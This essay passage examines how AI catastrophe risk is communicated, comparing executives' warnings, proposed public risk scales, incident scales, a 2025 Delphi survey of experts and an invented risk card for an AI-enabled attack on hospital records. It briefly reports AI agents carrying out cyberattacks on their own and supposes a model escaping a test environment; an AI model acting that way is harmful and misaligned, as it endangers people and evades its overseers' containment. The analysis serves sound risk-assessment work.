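In mid-September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies warned the public within days of one another. ABC News reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "serious" risks, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI acknowledged AI could go "very badly". Elon Musk of xAI pointed to his 2014 post saying AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The statements called for slower development. They came after a safety researcher resigned and new details emerged of cyberattacks that AI systems had carried out on their own, including one involving about 700 agents.

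Specialists disagreed about the worst case, in which AI escapes human control and kills millions of people or everyone. Some told ABC News that this outcome was likely if the industry failed to impose adequate safeguards, while others called it vague and far-fetched. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, thought existential risk got media hype "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening".

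Nobody seems to have published a survey showing whether these warnings changed what people believe or do. The tornado research suggests that such a survey should cover actions as well as opinions, for instance whether companies restricted what their AI agents could access.

A harsher criticism is that the warnings are marketing, since saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. Executives do gain from appearing formidable and responsible. A call for everyone to slow down may also help a company that is already ahead.

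The best reply is that the companies have also done things that cost them money. OpenAI restricted its own staff's use of Astra in August, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November. An advertiser would not normally withhold the product. Some of the evidence also doesn't come from the companies' publicity, since the research organisations METR and Redwood Research both reported on the Hugging Face attack.

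A warning from someone with mixed motives is weaker evidence, though it may still be true. Suppose executives would issue such warnings 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 60% of the time if it were not. Someone who began at even odds should then become only 60% confident that the danger is serious. The details of the attacks deserve more weight than the adjectives in an executive's post.

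### When the event has never happened

No AI system has yet killed millions of people, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm ratio for warnings of such a catastrophe. A tornado warning expires within the hour, and people can then check whether a tornado occurred. The warning that "AI could go very badly" has no date, so it can never count as a false alarm. Even a warning that gives a rate takes a long time to test, because a few years without a catastrophe rule out only very high rates.

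People may lose patience with warnings even if few are false. Among Lim's respondents, beliefs about how often tornado warnings were wrong were unrelated to the actual rate. The public will probably form a similarly unreliable impression of AI warnings from headlines, and may count each year without a disaster as another false alarm.

A successful warning can also look false afterwards. If a developer announces that a model can break into hospital systems and the hospitals fix the flaws, no attack follows. To judge the warning, reviewers would have to check whether the flaws were real and whether the model could have used them. Volcanologists similarly judged many alerts appropriate even though no eruption followed.

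Developers can build a track record on smaller claims, such as warnings about a model's abilities. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it confirmed that warning 25 days later. If developers recorded every such warning and its outcome, outsiders could calculate each company's false-alarm ratio for claims about abilities, though this would not measure the chance of a catastrophe.

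The road-salting results apply only partly to AI risk. Advice worked better with a probability attached when the danger was an ordinary frost, but when it was a rare plunge in temperature, most people given only a percentage took no precaution. More people acted when the risk was compared with normal conditions. That comparison requires a known normal rate, which AI catastrophes don't have. A developer that publishes a small probability of disaster should therefore say in the same sentence what precaution it justifies and for whom.

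## What would a public scale for AI risk look like?

Developers wrote their tiers mainly for their own staff and for regulators. A few researchers have drafted scales for the public, often modelled on asteroid hazard scales. Some rate possible disasters, and others rate harm that has already occurred.

### Six colours for global catastrophes

In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) proposed six colours for comparing dangers as different as asteroids and AI. Each colour represents a range of probabilities that the danger will cause human extinction within 100 years, and a level of prevention borrowed from an earlier classification by Tonn and Stiefel.

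| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Level of prevention | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | Do nothing | The Sun becoming a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001% to 0.001% | Minor tax incentives | An asteroid like the one that hit at the end of the dinosaurs' era |
| Yellow | 0.001% to 0.1% | Major public programmes, such as a carbon tax | A supervolcanic eruption |
| Orange | 0.1% to 10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
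| Red | 10% to 100% | Rationing, population control and strict regulation | Failure to control AI |
| Purple | Imminent | An economy on a war footing | The Cuban missile crisis |

Most of the bands span a factor of 100 because the estimates are rough. Each colour describes a class of danger, whereas the Torino scale rates one asteroid at a time. Turchin and Denkenberger put the chance of an extinction-level impact at about one in a million per century, well inside the green band.

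Smaller disasters count too, because they might lead to extinction. The two researchers assume that a collapse of civilisation has a 10% chance of leading to extinction. They put the chance of a nuclear war that causes such a collapse at roughly 10% this century, so the chance of extinction by this route is about 10% × 10% = 1%, which is orange on the scale.

AI is the only danger they rated red, and their probabilities don't fully explain the rating. A second table in the paper, which sets probability against the size of the catastrophe, places AI with the wrong goals between 1% and 10%, which is the orange range. The red rating presumably reflects the extent of the damage, since they think such an AI could destroy all life on Earth and might spread through the universe. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the specialists' and superforecasters' medians were both in the orange range too,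 so the colour alone wouldn't show their eightfold disagreement.

### Prevention in place of probability

When nobody knows a risk's probability, Turchin and Denkenberger would choose its colour by how much prevention it requires. In a post introducing the scale, they wrote that for AI and most other serious risks "the required levels of prevention action are known", even though the probabilities are not.

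This seems circular. A minister who asks why AI needs strict regulation will be told that it is a red risk, but it is rated red because it needs strict regulation. The paper's rating of particle accelerator experiments is a small example of the problem. One estimate put the chance of a particular accelerator destroying the Earth below 2 in 100 million, which is low enough for a white rating. The researchers still rate such experiments green, partly because future machines will be more powerful, and conclude that "these risks should be monitored, so green is advisable".

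They reply that the right precaution often depends little on the exact probability, and this argument has some merit. By the same rule as for evacuations near a volcano, a $1 billion programme that would certainly prevent a $1 trillion disaster is worth the money if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%. An expert who puts the chance at 0.5% and another who puts it at 20% can therefore both support the programme without first agreeing on the size of the risk.

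But outsiders can infer from this agreement only that both experts put the risk above 0.1%. If the programme cost just $10 million, they could infer only that both put it above 0.001%, because a colour chosen this way depends on the cost of prevention as well as the danger.

The researchers' example also fits their scale badly. They write that an asteroid with a 5% chance of impact and one with a 25% chance would need nearly the same response. But if the impact would cause extinction, the first asteroid is orange and the second is red, and the recommended response is a Manhattan Project for the first and rationing for the second. It would be clearer to reserve the colours for estimated probabilities and publish the recommended precaution separately, with its cost and the lowest probability that would justify it.

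### A Torino scale for AI

The physicist Tommaso Dorigo called for an AI version of the Torino scale in a post on the science blogging site Science 2.0. He had recently signed an open letter that asked for a moratorium on AI development. His threat index combines five bands of likelihood with three levels of severity and runs from 0 to 10. Harm confined to particular places or systems rates up to 4, and major disruption of society rates 4 to 8. An existential threat rates 10 if its probability is above 1 in 10,000 and 9 if it is lower.

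The Torino scale rates even a very large asteroid 0 if its odds of impact are small enough, but Dorigo's index would rate an existential threat 9 even at odds of one in a billion. That is higher than its rating for a social upheaval that will quite possibly happen. His seven examples include job losses, AI weapons and a superintelligence with goals hostile to humanity. If research showed that the superintelligence was a thousand times less likely than people had feared, its rating could fall by only one point.

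Dorigo called his likelihood estimates "totally arbitrary" and warned against using the index to allocate resources. He hoped that arguing over the numbers would make people think about the threats with more discipline. That is a reasonable way for researchers to use a draft, but once a broadcaster reports that AI is "a 9", few viewers will learn how he chose the number.

### Rating harm already done

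Incident scales avoid guesses about probability because the event has already happened. The best-known model is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. It runs from 0 to 7, and each level is about ten times as serious as the one below. Raters consider the effects of radiation on people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the plant, and failures of safety systems, so they can also rate near misses. A fire at Spain's Vandellòs nuclear plant in 1989 released no radioactive material, but it was rated 3 because it disabled safety systems.

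After the tsunami of 11 March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator provisionally rated the accident at Fukushima a 4. It raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the top level and the same rating as Chernobyl, on 12 April. Most of the radioactive material had escaped in March, and the regulator raised the rating in April because it now had an estimate of the total, not because the plant had become more dangerous. The estimate was about a tenth of Chernobyl's release, but both accidents were above the threshold for 7. People who saw the rating jump by two levels could easily have thought there had been a second disaster.

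MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the severity of harm on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. A language model reads reports from a public database of AI incidents and rates each incident for 13 types of harm, including psychological harm. According to MIT, the model's ratings match the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts match each other. People submit the reports voluntarily, so an apparent rise in severe incidents may only mean that more people are reporting them.

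The tracker rates harm, so it has no equivalent of the Vandellòs rating. If a model escaped from a test environment and damaged nothing, the tracker would rate the incident negligible, even though the failed containment might be the most important thing about it.

Wisakanto and colleagues' method for assessing AI systems uses six harm levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. They multiplied successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55, and so on) and rounded the results, so the steps widen from a factor of about 20 to one of about 140. Their reason was that harm from AI can cascade through society.

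They also give equivalents in money, which come to $10 million per death for the first three levels. At that rate level 4 should start at $400 billion, but their table lists $40 billion. The table also lists fewer people losing their jobs for a year or more at level 5 (15,000) than at level 4 (12 million). These are probably mistakes, but an assessor who relied on these figures would rate some events too high.

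The research group MIT FutureTech prepared another five-level scale for a survey of experts. The same death toll can get quite different labels on the two scales.

| Deaths | MIT FutureTech's five levels | Wisakanto and colleagues' six levels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3, substantial | 1, marginal but non-trivial |
| 500 | 4, severe | 2, tragic |
| 10,000 | 4, severe | 3, severe |
| 100,000 | 4, severe | 4, devastating |
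| 5 million | 5, catastrophic | 5, extreme |
| 1 billion | 5, catastrophic | 6, globally catastrophic |

Incident scales also miss *diffuse harm*, which builds up over many events. MIT gives the example of workers displaced by automation. Or suppose a chatbot's poor financial advice costs 10 million people $50 each. The $500 million total would be severe on MIT FutureTech's scale, but each loss would be negligible and hardly anyone would report it. Economic statistics or surveys would have to measure this kind of harm.

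### What 272 experts expected

Another way to include diffuse harm is to ask about a type of risk over several years instead of a single event. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 272 specialists from 37 countries. They used the *Delphi method*, in which participants answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

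The specialists considered 24 risks, though each person rated only those they knew about. They divided 100 points among MIT FutureTech's five severity levels according to how likely they thought each level was within five years, so giving 20 points to "catastrophic" meant a 20% chance. They did this once assuming nobody took new precautions against AI risks and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The table gives the average answers for the five risks with the highest mean severity.

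| Risk | Mean severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The mean severities are almost identical, but the chance of catastrophe ranges from 12.8% to 21.5%. If Saeri and colleagues had asked for one severity score per risk, they would have missed most of that difference.

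Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With new precautions, five were still above 10%, and none was below 5%. Turchin and Denkenberger's probability bands, which they designed for extinction over a century, would make 18 of these risks red and the other six orange. Bands that broad would hardly help anyone choose between the risks.

"Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or damage such as a worldwide loss of privacy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be equally bad. A newspaper could easily report the 21% as a one-in-five chance of a million deaths, which the experts did not estimate.

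The experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is, especially for dangerous capabilities, misalignment and the concentration of power, which have no historical record. The published averages don't show this disagreement. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, but it describes only the uncertainty in the group's average. If half the experts had said 3% and the other half 40%, the average would still have been 21.5%. A public scale based on a panel like this should show the spread of answers as well as the average.

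The figures may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The study is still the closest thing to the expert group Turchin and Denkenberger wanted, which would pool its members' knowledge and report it to the public.

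### Official plans

No government seems to have adopted a public scale for AI risk. Raman and colleagues advise governments and developers to map the likelihood of intolerable outcomes against their severity, but they decline to recommend a standard severity scale.

Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, calls for developers to be open about known risks and report incidents quickly, and for independent experts to check how developers manage those risks. It doesn't mention a rating scale, but new international standards could include one. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of those standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

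A shared incident scale would make quick reporting more useful, but early ratings would have to be provisional. The same announcement discusses a recent cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, but investigations were still going on. A rating published that day could have been wrong about both the cause and the damage.

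### An invented case, rated two ways

The following example is invented. A developer finds that its new model can, without human help, break into the software that hospitals use for patient records. Five outside assessors consider an attack that shuts down records across a country for a week. They agree that it would kill between 1,000 and 5,000 people. Four of them put the chance of such an attack in the next 12 months between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200, and the fifth puts it at 1 in 50.

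To get a single grade, the assessors can use Wisakanto and colleagues' matrix, which combines one of six harm levels with one of nine likelihood levels to give a grade from 0 to 9. The death toll is at harm level 3, so the first four assessors' likelihood estimates give a grade of 5 and the fifth's gives a 6. Under this method, a team that still disagrees after discussion uses the highest well-justified estimate, so the model gets a 6.

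A grade of 6 fits in a headline, and a regulator can use grades to sort 50 models in a minute or require developers to report any model that reaches 6. But a danger with less than a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 500 million people also rates 6, and a hospital can't tell from the grade that it is at risk. If the fifth assessor changed her estimate to 1 in 150, the grade would drop to 5 even if her colleagues kept theirs. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a single metric "loses critical information", and their workbook also gives separate grades and records the reasons for them.

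The alternative is a **card** like this one.

| Cyberattack on hospital records | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Severity | 1,000 to 5,000 deaths if records were unavailable nationwide for a week |
| Likelihood | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 in the next 12 months with present safeguards; four of five assessors say 1 in 200 or less |
| Strength of evidence | Strong for the model's ability, because it broke into nine of ten copies of real hospital systems; weak for the likelihood, because no comparable attack has happened |
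| Date | 1 February 2027 |
| Expiry | 1 May 2027, unless the assessors renew it |
| Advice for hospitals | Install the latest security update within 72 hours and rehearse working on paper |
| Advice for software makers | Fix the remaining flaws by 1 March |
| Advice for government | Check that hospitals have installed the update |
| Advice for patients | Keep your appointments; you don't need to do anything |

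A hospital manager can act on this card without knowing anything about AI ratings. Separate advice is useful because the people at risk often can't reduce that risk themselves. Saeri and colleagues' panel considered users and the public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI.

The card also shows that the assessors disagree only about the likelihood. If most hospitals install the update, a new card in May can lower the likelihood without changing the other figures.

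The card has drawbacks too. Comparing 50 cards takes much longer than comparing 50 grades, and a journalist in a hurry may reduce this card to "up to 5,000 deaths". The likelihood range comes from five people's opinions but looks like a measurement. As in the experiments on weather forecasts, some readers may see a small probability and take no precaution. The advice also has to come from someone who understands hospitals, and an AI developer may not employ anyone who does.

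Criminals can read the card too, and would learn that hospital records are a promising target. The assessors could withhold it until the software makers had an update ready, as security researchers often do with ordinary flaws, but hospitals would have no warning until then.
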